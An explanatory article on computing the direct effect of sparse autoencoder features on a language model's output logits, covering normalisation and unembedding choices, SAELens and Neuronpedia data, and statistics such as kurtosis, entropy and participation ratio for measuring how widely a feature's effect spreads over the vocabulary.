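# The direct effect of sparse autoencoder features on output logits, and what its spread over the vocabulary shows

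## Sparse autoencoder features and the model's output layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations to split them into many separate units, called features. Each feature has a direction, a fixed vector that represents its contribution to the model's internal state. Multiplying this vector by the model's output matrix gives one number for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model can produce. That number is the feature's direct effect on the token, which is how much the feature raises or lowers the token's score without acting through any later layer. The full list of numbers is the feature's footprint, also called its "logit weight distribution" or "direct-logit vector".

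Some features directly affect the logits of a few tokens, such as closing brackets, and leave the rest of the vocabulary almost unchanged. Others raise the logits of large parts of the vocabulary and lower the remainder. Whether a narrow effect indicates that a feature has a single clear function depends on how the output layer transforms a vector and how much of the feature's influence reaches that layer directly.

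### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 on which much of this research runs, has 50,257 of them. Given a text, the model computes one score per token for what comes next. This score is the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

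Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Now add the same constant c to every logit. A factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. A single logit therefore means nothing by itself, and only differences between logits count. (Raising one token's logit by 1 while the others stay put multiplies its odds against each of them by e, about 2.7.)

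A feature that added 0.3 to all 50,257 logits would not change any prediction, so the zero point of a feature's list of logit effects is a matter of choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), the Anthropic study that first computed such lists for SAE features, shifts each list so that its median is zero. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023), which measures the effects of whole layers, subtracts the mean over the vocabulary.

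### From the residual stream to the logits

Between input and output, the model keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. In the largest GPT-2 this vector has 1,600 entries. It starts as the embedding of the current token, x_0. Each layer then adds the output of its attention block, which moves information between positions, and of its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. After L layers:

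x_final = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Layers read from it through a linear projection and write to it by addition, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. So the output of layer 8, for example, is still one of the terms that sum to the residual stream after the last layer.

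Two steps remain, the final normalisation and the unembedding. Many models use RMSNorm for the normalisation, and then the two steps together are:

logits = W_U · G · x_final / σ(x_final)

The factor σ is the root mean square of the vector's entries, G is a diagonal matrix of learned gains, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the average is a fixed linear operation, so one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, along with the gains and the bias.

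The only remaining obstacle to treating the logits as a plain sum is σ. It depends on the whole vector, so each component slightly affects how much all the others contribute. McGrath and colleagues hold σ at the value it had when the model processed the text, which lets the logits split exactly into one contribution per component.

The embedding matrix, W_E, is at the other end of the model and gives each input token its starting vector. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses one matrix to embed tokens and the transpose of that matrix to unembed them, as nostalgebraist (2020) explains in *interpreting GPT*. Other models learn two untied matrices. The simplest case that Elhage and colleagues treat is an untied model with no layers between the two matrices. This model can only predict the next token from the current one, so the best it can do is match how often one token follows another.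 For example, the vector for "Barack" should give a high score to "Obama" and not to "Barack". Elhage and colleagues therefore warn against thinking of the unembedding as the inverse of the embedding, despite its name.

GPT-2 ties its embeddings, using the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. An input vector sent straight to the output therefore puts nearly all the probability on the input token itself, as nostalgebraist noted. A feature whose direction resembles the vector for a name may represent the name the model has just processed, or it may promote that name as the next token, and its direct effect on the logits can look the same either way. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, describe an example in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. Their feature 18206 raises the logits of women's names and also fires on women's names, most strongly on the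 second piece of a name that the tokeniser has split, such as the "ole" in "Carole". They could not say exactly what was going on, and gave the tied embedding as the reason.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Individual neurons are poor units for analyzing a network because most of them respond to several unrelated things. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The suspected cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons. This works as long as few features are active at once.

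An SAE tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model, encodes it as a list of feature activations and decodes the list back into an approximation of x:

encode: f_i(x) = ReLU( W_e (x − b_d) + b_e )_i

decode: x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. The vector d_i is the feature's decoder direction. The decoder bias b_d is a constant baseline that is subtracted before encoding and added back afterwards, so the features don't have to represent it. The bias b_e shifts the level at which each feature switches on. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the SAE fails to capture. Both b_d and the reconstruction error also contribute to the logits, but no feature's footprint includes these contributions.

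Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer with 512 neurons.

Each feature thus has two vectors. Its row of the encoder matrix W_e (the reading side) determines which activations switch it on, and its decoder direction is the writing side. The two equations don't require these vectors to point the same way. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made them identical by using one matrix and its transpose. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it, and they wanted to avoid ambiguity about which to interpret. This also halved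 the memory. They saw no loss of performance on residual-stream activations, but some on MLP activations.

The pattern of a feature's direct effects on the output logits comes from its decoder vector alone, while the texts on which it fires are evidence about its encoder vector. Because the two vectors can differ, a feature can fire on a narrow range of texts and promote a broad range of tokens, or the reverse.

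The SAE's training objective has no term for the model's output, so an SAE could in principle learn patterns in the text that the model does not use. Bricken and colleagues treat the features' effects on the logits as a check against this. If a feature fires on Arabic text and its decoder direction also favours Arabic tokens, the SAE was not trained to produce that agreement.

### Direct effect and full effect

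Suppose the SAE sits on the residual stream at layer 8 of a 12-layer model, and one of its features is active. Its contribution, the activation times the decoder direction, can reach the output in two ways:

- **direct:** feature at layer 8 → residual stream → final normalisation → unembedding → logits
- **indirect:** feature at layer 8 → one or more of layers 9 to 12 → residual stream → final normalisation → unembedding → logits

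A feature's direct effect on the output logits is the part of its full effect that travels along the residual stream without passing through any later block. Four later layers contain eight blocks, and a route can pass through any combination of them, so there are 255 indirect routes besides the direct one, not counting detours through other token positions.

McGrath and colleagues give the exact definitions, which come from causal inference. The model is run on a text, every activation is recorded, and then one component is changed. The direct effect is the resulting change in the logits when all other components are held at their recorded values. The full effect, which they call the "total effect", is the change when everything downstream is recomputed. They apply these definitions to whole layers, but the same definitions work for a single feature. If a feature directly adds 2.0 to the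 logit of "dog", and an MLP block in layer 10 subtracts 1.5 in response to the feature, the direct effect is 2.0 and the full effect is 0.5.

The direct effect is also limited to the token position where the feature is active, because only attention carries information between positions. A feature active on the third word of a sentence can influence the prediction after the tenth word only through a later attention block.

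A footprint takes much less compute to find than a full effect. It needs only the weights, because multiplying the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix gives a number for every token without running the model on any text. Measuring a full effect means running the model with and without the feature, and the result can vary from text to text. Cunningham and colleagues measured the full effect of a feature that fires on apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the logit that fell most was that of "s", the token one would expect after an apostrophe in a possessive or in "let's". About 12,000 other logits also fell, most of them too little to show on the plot.

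An ordinary gradient of the output with respect to a feature doesn't isolate the feature's direct effect, because it combines all the routes from the feature to the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses the same problem for another kind of component by blocking the gradient at every component except the source. This leaves only the direct influence, including influence that skips many layers.

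### Where the method came from

The practice began with a 2020 post on the web forum LessWrong by a writer called nostalgebraist. The post took GPT-2's residual stream partway through the network, applied the output step that normally follows only the last layer, and examined the resulting probabilities. This technique is called the "logit lens". Very early layers often gave nonsense, while later ones gave plausible predictions that settled towards the final one. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the model's early prediction was "oreceptor", which became the correct "oregressive" in later layers.

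A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function, in which case the logit lens would produce gibberish. Nostalgebraist's explanation for why the lens works is that each layer only adds to what is already there, which tends to keep the whole network in one coordinate system, and that the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

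Elhage and colleagues argued that, because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, one can multiply each attention head's or neuron's output weights by the unembedding to see how that component directly affects the logits. For a neuron, this effect is a simple linear function. In the last MLP layer it is the neuron's entire effect on the output, apart from normalisation, but in deeper networks one also has to work out how earlier MLP layers affect later ones. The technique is now known as direct logit attribution. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) classes it as a generalisation of the logit lens and notes that unembedding a vector cannot measure indirect effects. It remains a standard tool. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), for example, uses it to divide a next-token logit among attention heads and the prompt positions they draw on.

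In 2023 Bricken and colleagues calculated the direct effect of each SAE feature on the logits. Their features came from inside the MLP layer, so they multiplied each feature's direction by that layer's output weights, then by an approximation of the normalisation and by the unembedding. For every feature, they published the texts on which it fires and the tokens it promotes. One feature fires on Arabic script, and the tokens it promotes are Arabic characters and the byte fragments from which the tokeniser builds them. Setting this feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, as those tokens suggested it would. But the model had a single layer, with nothing after the MLP except the output step, so the direct and full effects had to agree, apart from the rescaling in the normalisation. Bricken and colleagues chose such a small model partly because it made effects on the logits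 easy to analyse.

Bloom and Lin applied the same calculation to layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where four more layers separate a feature from the output. They cautioned that the direct contribution does not capture a feature's whole effect, but did not establish how misleading it might be.

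## Computing a feature's direct effect on every token

### The footprint and the full logit

Let d be a feature's decoder direction and u_t the unembedding vector of token t, which is that token's row of W_U. When the feature is active with strength f, it adds f·d to the residual stream. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the feature's direct share of token t's logit is f times d · u_t, apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation. Leaving out the activation gives a number that depends on the weights alone:

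r_t = d · u_t

The footprint r is the list of these numbers for the whole vocabulary. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) treats vectors as rows and writes r = d W_U, while *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* puts the matrix first and writes W_U d. Both forms give the same numbers. In GPT-2 small, d has 768 entries and r has 50,257.

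The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so r_t = |d| |u_t| cos θ_t. A token can therefore have a large entry because its vector points the same way as d or because its vector is long.

To see what the footprint leaves out, take an SAE on the residual stream after layer ℓ. It splits the stream exactly into features, decoder bias and reconstruction error, a split that Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, also use. Layers after ℓ then add their attention and MLP outputs, a_k and m_k. Writing e for the reconstruction error, the logit of token t is:

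logit_t = [ Σ_i f_i r_i,t + b_d · u_t + e · u_t + Σ_k>ℓ (a_k + m_k) · u_t ] / σ + c_t

Here u_t already includes the gains of the final normalisation, σ is the scale that normalisation divides by, and c_t is a constant for each token that comes from LayerNorm's learned bias. RMSNorm has no such bias, so c_t is zero in models that use it. The embedding and the layers up to ℓ have no separate terms because the SAE's input already contains their outputs.

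Footprints appear only in the first sum. The decoder bias adds the same vector at every position, while the error varies by position. A feature's indirect effects are in the last sum, as part of the later layers' outputs. The equation is exact for a completed forward pass, but it does not give the logits of a second pass without the feature, because removing the feature would also change the later layers' outputs and σ.

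One term of the first sum, with its division by σ, is the feature's attribution on a given prompt:

attribution of feature i to token t = f_i r_i,t / σ

Suppose a feature has activation f = 12, its footprint is 0.5 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", and σ is 3. The feature then adds 2.0 to the logit of "dog" and 0.8 to that of "cat". The difference of 1.2 multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by about 3.3. The attribution changes from prompt to prompt because f and σ vary, while the footprint stays the same.

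### An example with eight tokens

A small example model has a two-dimensional residual stream and eight tokens. The first token has the unembedding vector (7, 1), the next three have (−1, 1) and the last four have (−1, −1). Feature P has the decoder direction (1, 0), so its footprint is the list of the unembedding vectors' first coordinates. Feature Q has the decoder direction (0, 1), so its footprint is the list of their second coordinates.

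The table gives both footprints and the token probabilities that result when one of the features has activation 1 and σ is 1. All eight logits start out equal, so each token has a probability of 12.5% before the feature's effect is added.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Footprint of P | Footprint of Q | Probability with P | Probability with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 1) | 7 | 1 | 99.8% | 22.0% |
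| 2, 3 and 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0.03% each | 22.0% each |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0.03% each | 3.0% each |

Feature P's direct effect separates one token from the rest, while feature Q's splits the vocabulary in half. Both decoder directions have length 1, so this difference comes entirely from the unembedding vectors.

The 99.8% depends heavily on both σ and the logits before P's contribution. With σ at 10 instead of 1, the same activation of P adds only 0.7 to the first logit and subtracts 0.1 from the others, so the first token's probability rises from 12.5% to about 24%. With σ back at 1, P multiplies the odds of the first token by e to the power 8, or about 2,980. If the rest of the model has given that token a probability of one in a million, P raises it to only about 0.3%, and another token is still the most likely.

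### Choices that change the numbers

Two researchers can compute different direct effects for the same feature of the same model, depending on the choices they make. Some choices only rescale the effects or shift them all by the same amount. Others change the order of the tokens, which is more serious because most people look only at the top of the list.

The gains of the final normalisation can change the order of tokens in a feature's footprint, because they weight the entries of the stream differently. If d = (1, 1) and tokens A and B have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the raw W_U gives both tokens a footprint entry of 1. With gains of 2 and 0.5, the true entries are 2 for A and 0.5 for B.

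The usual remedy is to merge the gains into W_U, as Elhage and colleagues suggested, which is called folding. *Further Comments*, a developers' note on folding, gives the algebra. If W_ln is the diagonal matrix of gains, the weights W become W_ln W, and the normalisation's bias b becomes an extra output bias, b W. For the unembedding, this extra bias is the constant c_t, which a footprint leaves out because it is the same whichever features are active.

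The same note also covers the other half of LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the stream's entries. The result always averages zero, so any part of the weights that responds equally to all entries has no effect and can be set to zero. The part of d with equal entries therefore never reaches the logits. If it stays in d and the weights still respond to it, the footprint will include effects that the model does not produce.

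Papers differ in how they handle the scale, σ. McGrath and colleagues freeze σ at its value on a real prompt, which gives an attribution in real logits, but only for that prompt and position. Duan leaves σ out and uses d W_U. Liu and Deng wanted a method that needs no text, so they apply the final normalisation to the decoder direction as if it were the only thing in the stream.

With RMSNorm, normalising d alone multiplies the whole footprint by √n / |d|, because the root mean square of a vector with n entries is its length divided by √n. For a direction of length 1 in a stream of 1,600 entries, the factor is 40. In the eight-token model it is √2, so P's entry for the first token becomes 9.9 instead of 7. The order of the tokens doesn't change, but the size of the effect no longer corresponds to any ordinary forward pass, where σ is computed from the whole stream and the feature is usually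 a small part of it.

Liu and Deng acknowledge that this is an approximation, and argue that their claims depend on the order in which it ranks features. To check whether the approximation preserves that order, they computed scores with and without the normalisation for 128 attention heads in eight layers of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. The average rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was between 0.90 and 0.99 for features on the query side of attention and between 0.88 and 0.98 on the key side.

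These are good figures, but they measure how features take part in attention, not how they affect tokens. The comparison was also with scores that had no normalisation. Comparing with the scale in real forward passes would have meant running the model on a corpus, which the researchers had set out to avoid. For footprints, the algebra is more informative than the experiment. The factor √n / |d| is the same for every feature if all decoder directions have the same length, so it can change a ranking of features by the size of their entries only if the lengths differ.

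Liu and Deng's method has to be modified slightly for GPT-2 by leaving out the LayerNorm bias. Applying the full LayerNorm to a single decoder direction would add the same vector, b W_U, to every feature's direct effect on the logits, so the same tokens would tend to rank higher for many features. The models Liu and Deng studied, Gemma and Llama, don't have this problem because they use RMSNorm, which has no bias.

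The scale also affects some measures of dispersion. Liu and Deng found that, without the normalisation, their entropy measure clustered near its maximum, with a few extreme outliers. A footprint also leaves out any effect a component has by changing σ, which is the main effect of some components. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes "entropy neurons", whose output changes the length of the stream but has almost no effect on the relative ranking of tokens.

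Subtracting the mean over tokens is a simpler matter, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. One subtracts the average unembedding vector from every token's vector, and each footprint then averages zero. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the documentation of a widely used library for examining language models, gives a practical reason: components that add something to every logit are otherwise misleading. A feature that adds 5.2 to "cat" looks like a strong "cat" feature until one finds that it adds 5.0 to the average token. After centring, the entry is 0.2. Centring can also change an entry's sign, so "promotes" and "suppresses" mean little for a list that has not had its mean removed. It cannot change the order. (The eight unembedding vectors in the example add up to zero, so that model is already centred.)

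The steps already applied may depend on how the researcher loaded the model. The older loader in TransformerLens folds the normalisation and centres the weights by default. Version 3.0 recommends a new loader that keeps the weights as published, with a compatibility mode that restores the old behaviour. The same code for W_U d can therefore give different values under the two loaders. Leaving out the centring only shifts every token's value by the same amount, but leaving out the normalisation's gains can change which tokens rank highest.

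After the unembedding, Gemma 2 replaces every logit z with 30 · tanh(z / 30), a "softcap" that keeps all logits between −30 and 30. The cap barely changes logits near zero, but it shrinks a small increase to about 79% of its size at a raw logit of 15, and to about 42% at 30. The final logits stay in the same order, but a feature has less effect on tokens that already score high, and a constant added to every logit no longer cancels exactly. Duan keeps the softcap when running the model, but treats the footprints as descriptions of shape before the cap and doesn't compare their absolute size between model families.

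The length of d also needs a convention. Doubling a decoder direction and halving the feature's activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the footprint. Many SAEs avoid this ambiguity by giving all decoder directions the same length. Duan sampled 300 features from each of four dictionaries and found no variation in decoder length in those for GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation of the length was 26% of the mean. Differences in raw size between Llama Scope footprints therefore partly reflect arbitrary decoder lengths, unless one first rescales each direction to length 1 and adjusts its activations to match.

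Footprints differ in size even when decoder vectors have equal lengths. In the three dictionaries where decoder length doesn't vary, the overall size of the footprint (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) had a standard deviation of about 19% of its mean. This variation is a real difference between features, because some directions line up with the unembedding vectors better than others.

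The formula assumes that d is a vector in the residual stream. This is true for an SAE on the stream itself, and for one on the output of an MLP or attention block if the model adds that output to the stream unchanged. In the second case, the features decompose only the block's output, and the stream's contents before the block become another term outside the first sum.

If an SAE is trained on activations inside a block, d must first be multiplied by the matrix that maps those activations into the residual stream. For the hidden neurons of an MLP, which Bricken and colleagues used, this is the MLP's output weight matrix. For the outputs of attention heads, before the block combines them, it is the attention output matrix W_O, so the footprint is W_U W_O d. Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream, so the calculation for an SAE placed before that step must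 include a second set of gains and a second scale.

### Tokens with long unembedding vectors

Since r_t contains the factor |u_t|, a token with a long unembedding vector has a large positive or negative entry for most directions. Such tokens appear at the top or bottom of many features' lists, whatever those features represent.

In the eight-token model, the first token's vector is about 7.1 long and the others are about 1.4 long. As d turns through a full circle, the first token has the highest entry for 46% of directions and the lowest for another 46%. Feature Q gives the first token an entry of 1, the same as tokens 2 to 4, even though Q's direction is about 82 degrees from the first token's vector and only 45 degrees from theirs.

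Scaling every token's vector to the same length turns the footprint into a list of cosines. Q's entries become 0.14 for the first token and 0.71 for tokens 2 to 4. *Sparse Readout Prism*, a collection of dictionaries for decomposing unembedding matrices, first centres W_U and rescales its rows in this way. Neither list is the correct one, because they measure different things. The cosines are a better guide to which tokens the direction resembles, but they are no longer effects on logits. The model uses the first token's long vector, so Q raises that token's logit as much as it raises each of the other three.

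### Why a footprint cannot be one token alone

A footprint in GPT-2 small has 50,257 entries, but they are all determined by a direction with only 768. The possible footprints therefore form a space whose dimension is the rank of W_U, which is at most 768. In the eight-token model, the limit is two. A direction (a, b) gives 7a + b for the first token, −a + b for the next three and −a − b for the last four, and every footprint has this form.

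A feature in GPT-2 small generally cannot raise exactly one token's logit while directly changing all the others by the same amount. Making the other 50,256 entries equal requires satisfying 50,255 equations with only 768 unknowns, and in general the only solution is the zero vector.

Feature P seems to be a counterexample, because adding 1 to every entry of its footprint gives (8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), but this works only because the other seven vectors have the same first coordinate. If the last token's vector were (−2, −1) instead of (−1, −1), no direction would have a pure one-token footprint. Tokens 2 to 4 can never have one, because they share a single vector and every direction affects them equally.

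There is also an exact limit on how much of a footprint can fall on one token. A token's share of a footprint is its squared entry divided by the sum of all the squared entries. The largest share that any direction can give token t is the t-th diagonal entry of the matrix that projects onto the space of possible footprints. The diagonal entries of such a matrix add up to its rank, so the average of these largest shares over the vocabulary is the rank divided by the number of tokens. For GPT-2 small this average is at most 768 / 50,257, or about 1.5%. For the eight-token model it is 2 / 8, or 25%, although the first token, with its long vector, can reach 87.5%.

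This is compatible with a sharp peak. If the unembedding vectors were random and equally long, a direction aligned with one of them would give that token an entry about 28 times the typical size of the others, since √768 is roughly 28. The peak would be obvious on any plot, but it would account for only about 1.5% of the sum of squared entries because there are so many small ones. In a real model, tokens for variants of the same word tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so a feature that raises the logit of one usually raises the logits of the rest.

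### The procedure

The steps below produce a footprint for an SAE on the residual stream, followed by an attribution on one prompt.

```
# footprint: weights only
W = W_U with the final normalisation's gains folded in   # one row per token
W = W - (average row of W)                               # centre over tokens
if the model uses LayerNorm:
    d = d - (average entry of d)
n = length of d
r = W · (d / n)                                          # the footprint
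top, bottom = the ten largest and ten smallest entries of r

# attribution: one prompt, one position
f     = activation of the feature
sigma = scale of the final normalisation in this pass
contribution = f · n · r / sigma                         # in logits
```

For an SAE inside a block, one first multiplies d by the block's output matrix. In Gemma 2, the computed contribution is to the logits before the softcap is applied.

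Computing the direct effect of one feature on every token takes few resources, but a dictionary of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small yields about 1.2 billion numbers, which take up almost 5 gigabytes at four bytes each. It therefore makes sense to process the features in batches and keep only summaries of the results.

### What SAELens and Neuronpedia provide

Few researchers write all of this code themselves. SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* describes an open-source library, maintained by Joseph Bloom and David Chanin, for training SAEs and loading ones that others have trained. The library supplies the decoder directions, and a single multiplication by the model's unembedding gives each feature's direct effect on every token. A companion package, SAEDashboard, builds an information page for each feature and can export the data to Neuronpedia. SAEDashboard's example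 code first rescales every decoder direction to length 1, so the direct effects of different features are computed from directions of the same length.

Neuronpedia is a public website with more than 50 million features and other vectors. A feature's page shows the texts that activate it most, how often it is active and the tokens at the two ends of its footprint, under the headings "positive logits" and "negative logits". For one feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the positive list clearly shows variants of one word rising together, with " densities" and " density" at 1.47 and " Density" at 1.44. The negative list begins with " Swin" at −0.77 and "serviceWorker" at −0.74 and has no apparent theme.

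On another Neuronpedia page, for a feature in layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B, the ten positive tokens include " Contest", " Gut", "uthor" and several bits of punctuation, and all ten have the value 0.07. The gap between the two lists' values doesn't mean that the first feature is 20 times as strong, because the features come from different models and different SAEs, and the size of an entry depends on the scale of W_U, the length of d and the typical activation. Comparing entries within one list is safer. In the first list, a few related tokens have positive values much larger in magnitude than the negative ones, while in the second, ten unrelated tokens are tied and the negative values are larger in magnitude.

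Neuronpedia's page for a Gemma 3 feature labelled "documentation links and related topics" lists the negative logits as positive numbers, from 0.51 for " official" down to 0.40. These are probably magnitudes without their minus signs, because the list runs from largest to smallest, and a list of the lowest raw values would start with the smallest.

Some automatic labelling methods also use a feature's direct effects on the logits to write its label. One method on Neuronpedia gives a language model the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most, along with the text around its strongest activation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, computed W_U d for each feature and used the most promoted tokens in its explanations. A label written this way will tend to match the feature's direct effects, so the match is not independent evidence that the label is right.

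Ten tokens are also a small sample of a vocabulary. Bloom and Lin's feature 89, in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, seemed from its page to promote tokens made of a space and two capital letters. When they plotted its direct effect on every token, with all-capital tokens in a separate colour, they found that it also raised the logits of many all-capital tokens of other lengths.

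## Measuring how widely the effect is spread over the vocabulary

A plot of a feature's direct effects on all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary shows whether the feature acts on a few tokens or many. Nobody can inspect a plot for each of 24,576 features, so researchers summarize each feature's effects with a few statistics and compare those. About a dozen such statistics are in use, and some of them rank the same two features in opposite orders.

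All of these measures depend only on the list of values, so shuffling the values among the tokens would not change them. A feature that raises " density", " densities" and " Density" gets the same result as one that raises three unrelated words by the same amounts. The tokeniser also affects the result, because one word with several spellings counts as several tokens.

In the formulas below, V is the number of tokens, r_t is the feature's direct effect on token t, and r̄ is the average of these effects over the vocabulary.

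### Standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis

Bloom and Lin, in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, describe each footprint with three standard statistics:

standard deviation: s = √( Σ_t (r_t − r̄)² / V )

skewness = Σ_t (r_t − r̄)³ / (V s³)

kurtosis = Σ_t (r_t − r̄)⁴ / (V s⁴)

The standard deviation is the typical distance of an entry from the average. It measures the spread of the values, not how many tokens the feature affects. In the eight-token example, the narrow feature P has a larger standard deviation (2.65) than the broad feature Q (1).

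Skewness is positive when the extreme entries lie mostly above the average, and negative when they lie mostly below it. It is zero for any symmetric list, such as Q's footprint or a footprint with one large positive entry, one negative entry of the same size, and zeros everywhere else.

Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from extreme entries. It uses the fourth power of each entry's distance from the average, so an entry ten standard deviations away contributes 10,000 times as much as an entry one standard deviation away. Bloom and Lin use the standard form, in which a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) subtract 3 to get the excess kurtosis. They study the weights of single MLP neurons instead of SAE features, but a neuron's output vector has a footprint in the same sense as a decoder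 direction.

The lowest possible excess kurtosis is −2, which occurs when half the entries equal one number and half equal another, as in Q. The highest is V − 5 + 1/(V − 1), which occurs when all entries but one are equal. This maximum is 3.14 for eight tokens, which P reaches, and about 50,252 for GPT-2's vocabulary.

No feature of GPT-2 small could come close to 50,252, the excess kurtosis of an effect on a single token, because every feature affects other tokens too. If the unembedding vectors were random, a feature's largest effect could reach 28 times the typical size, which would give an excess kurtosis of about 12.

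Kurtosis is the same for a peak above the average as for one below it, so Avrahamy and colleagues use the sign of the skewness to separate directions that promote tokens from directions that suppress them. To find the tokens that cause a high kurtosis, they pick those more than k standard deviations from the average, with k set to 4, 6 or 8. If a direction's effects on the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary were Gaussian, about three tokens would be beyond 4 standard deviations by chance, and almost certainly none beyond 6.

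### Entropy and the effective number of tokens

Duan starts from each token's share of the footprint's absolute mass, which is the sum of all the entries with their signs removed:

q_t = |r_t| / Σ_j |r_j|

absolute-mass entropy: H = −Σ_t q_t ln q_t

top-k share = the sum of the k largest q_t

The entropy H is 0 when one token accounts for the whole effect and ln V when all V tokens have equal shares. Values in between are easier to interpret as exp(H). If m tokens have effects of equal size and the rest have none, each of the m shares is 1/m, so H is ln m and exp(H) is m. For any other distribution, exp(H) is the number of equally affected tokens that would give the same entropy, called the effective number of tokens.

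Suppose one token has half of the absolute mass and a hundred others share the rest equally. The feature affects 101 tokens, but the entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln 200, or about 3.0, and the effective number of tokens is 20.

The participation ratio comes from physics, where it measures how many sites a wave occupies. It is also a count of effective tokens, but it uses squared effects:

participation ratio = (Σ_t r_t²)² / Σ_t r_t⁴

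This formula also gives m when m entries are equal and the rest are zero. The two counts differ when the entries are unequal, because squaring reduces the weight of the small ones. P's entry of 7 makes up half of its absolute mass but 49/56, or 87.5%, of its squared mass. The effective number of tokens is therefore 5.3 when calculated from the entropy, while the participation ratio is 1.3.

If a footprint averages zero, its participation ratio is exactly the vocabulary size V divided by its kurtosis (without subtracting 3), so the two measures rank such features in opposite orders. A Gaussian footprint has a kurtosis of 3 and therefore a participation ratio of V/3.

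Duan also records the largest absolute entry and the footprint's length, √(Σ_t r_t²). Both measure the footprint's size, not how concentrated it is. Liu and Deng divide the length by √V, which makes it comparable across vocabularies of different sizes. If the footprint's entries average zero, the result is their standard deviation.

### Measures of the most promoted tokens

Liu and Deng concentrate on the top of the list. Write r_(1) for the largest entry, r_(2) for the next, and so on. Their entropy applies a softmax to the top k entries:

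p_i = exp(r_(i) / τ) / Σ_j≤k exp(r_(j) / τ)

softmax entropy = −Σ_i≤k p_i ln p_i

The temperature τ is normally 1, and the entropy is computed for the top 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens and for the whole vocabulary. For the whole vocabulary, the p_i are the next-token probabilities that would result if all the logits started out equal and the feature added its footprint once.

Four more of their measures use the entries without a softmax:

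share of positive mass = Σ_i≤k r_(i) / (sum of all positive entries)

Gini coefficient = 2 Σ_i i·a_i / (k Σ_i a_i) − (k + 1)/k, where a_1 to a_k are the top k entries in ascending order

coefficient of variation = (standard deviation of the top k) / (mean of the top k)

max/min ratio = r_(1) / r_(k)

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 when all k entries are equal and close to 1 when one entry is far larger than the others. The max/min ratio is the most promoted token's entry divided by the k-th token's. If a footprint over GPT-2's vocabulary were Gaussian, its highest entry would be about 4.2 standard deviations above the average and its hundredth highest about 2.9, so the ratio expected by chance for k = 100 is roughly 1.5.

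### The eight-token example

Feature P's footprint is one 7 and seven −1s. Feature Q's is four 1s and four −1s.

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.65 | 1 |
| Skewness | 2.27 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | 3.14 | −2 |
| Absolute-mass entropy | 1.67 | 2.08 |
| Effective number of tokens, exp(H) | 5.3 | 8 |
| Top-1 share of absolute mass | 50% | 12.5% |
| Participation ratio | 1.3 | 8 |
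| Softmax entropy, all eight tokens | 0.02 | 1.75 |
| Top-1 share of positive mass | 100% | 25% |

P is the narrower feature by every measure of concentration in the table, but how narrow it is depends on the measure. An effective number of 5.3 tokens is a strange description of a feature that separates one token from seven others. It is this high because the seven entries of −1 together have as much absolute mass as the single entry of 7.

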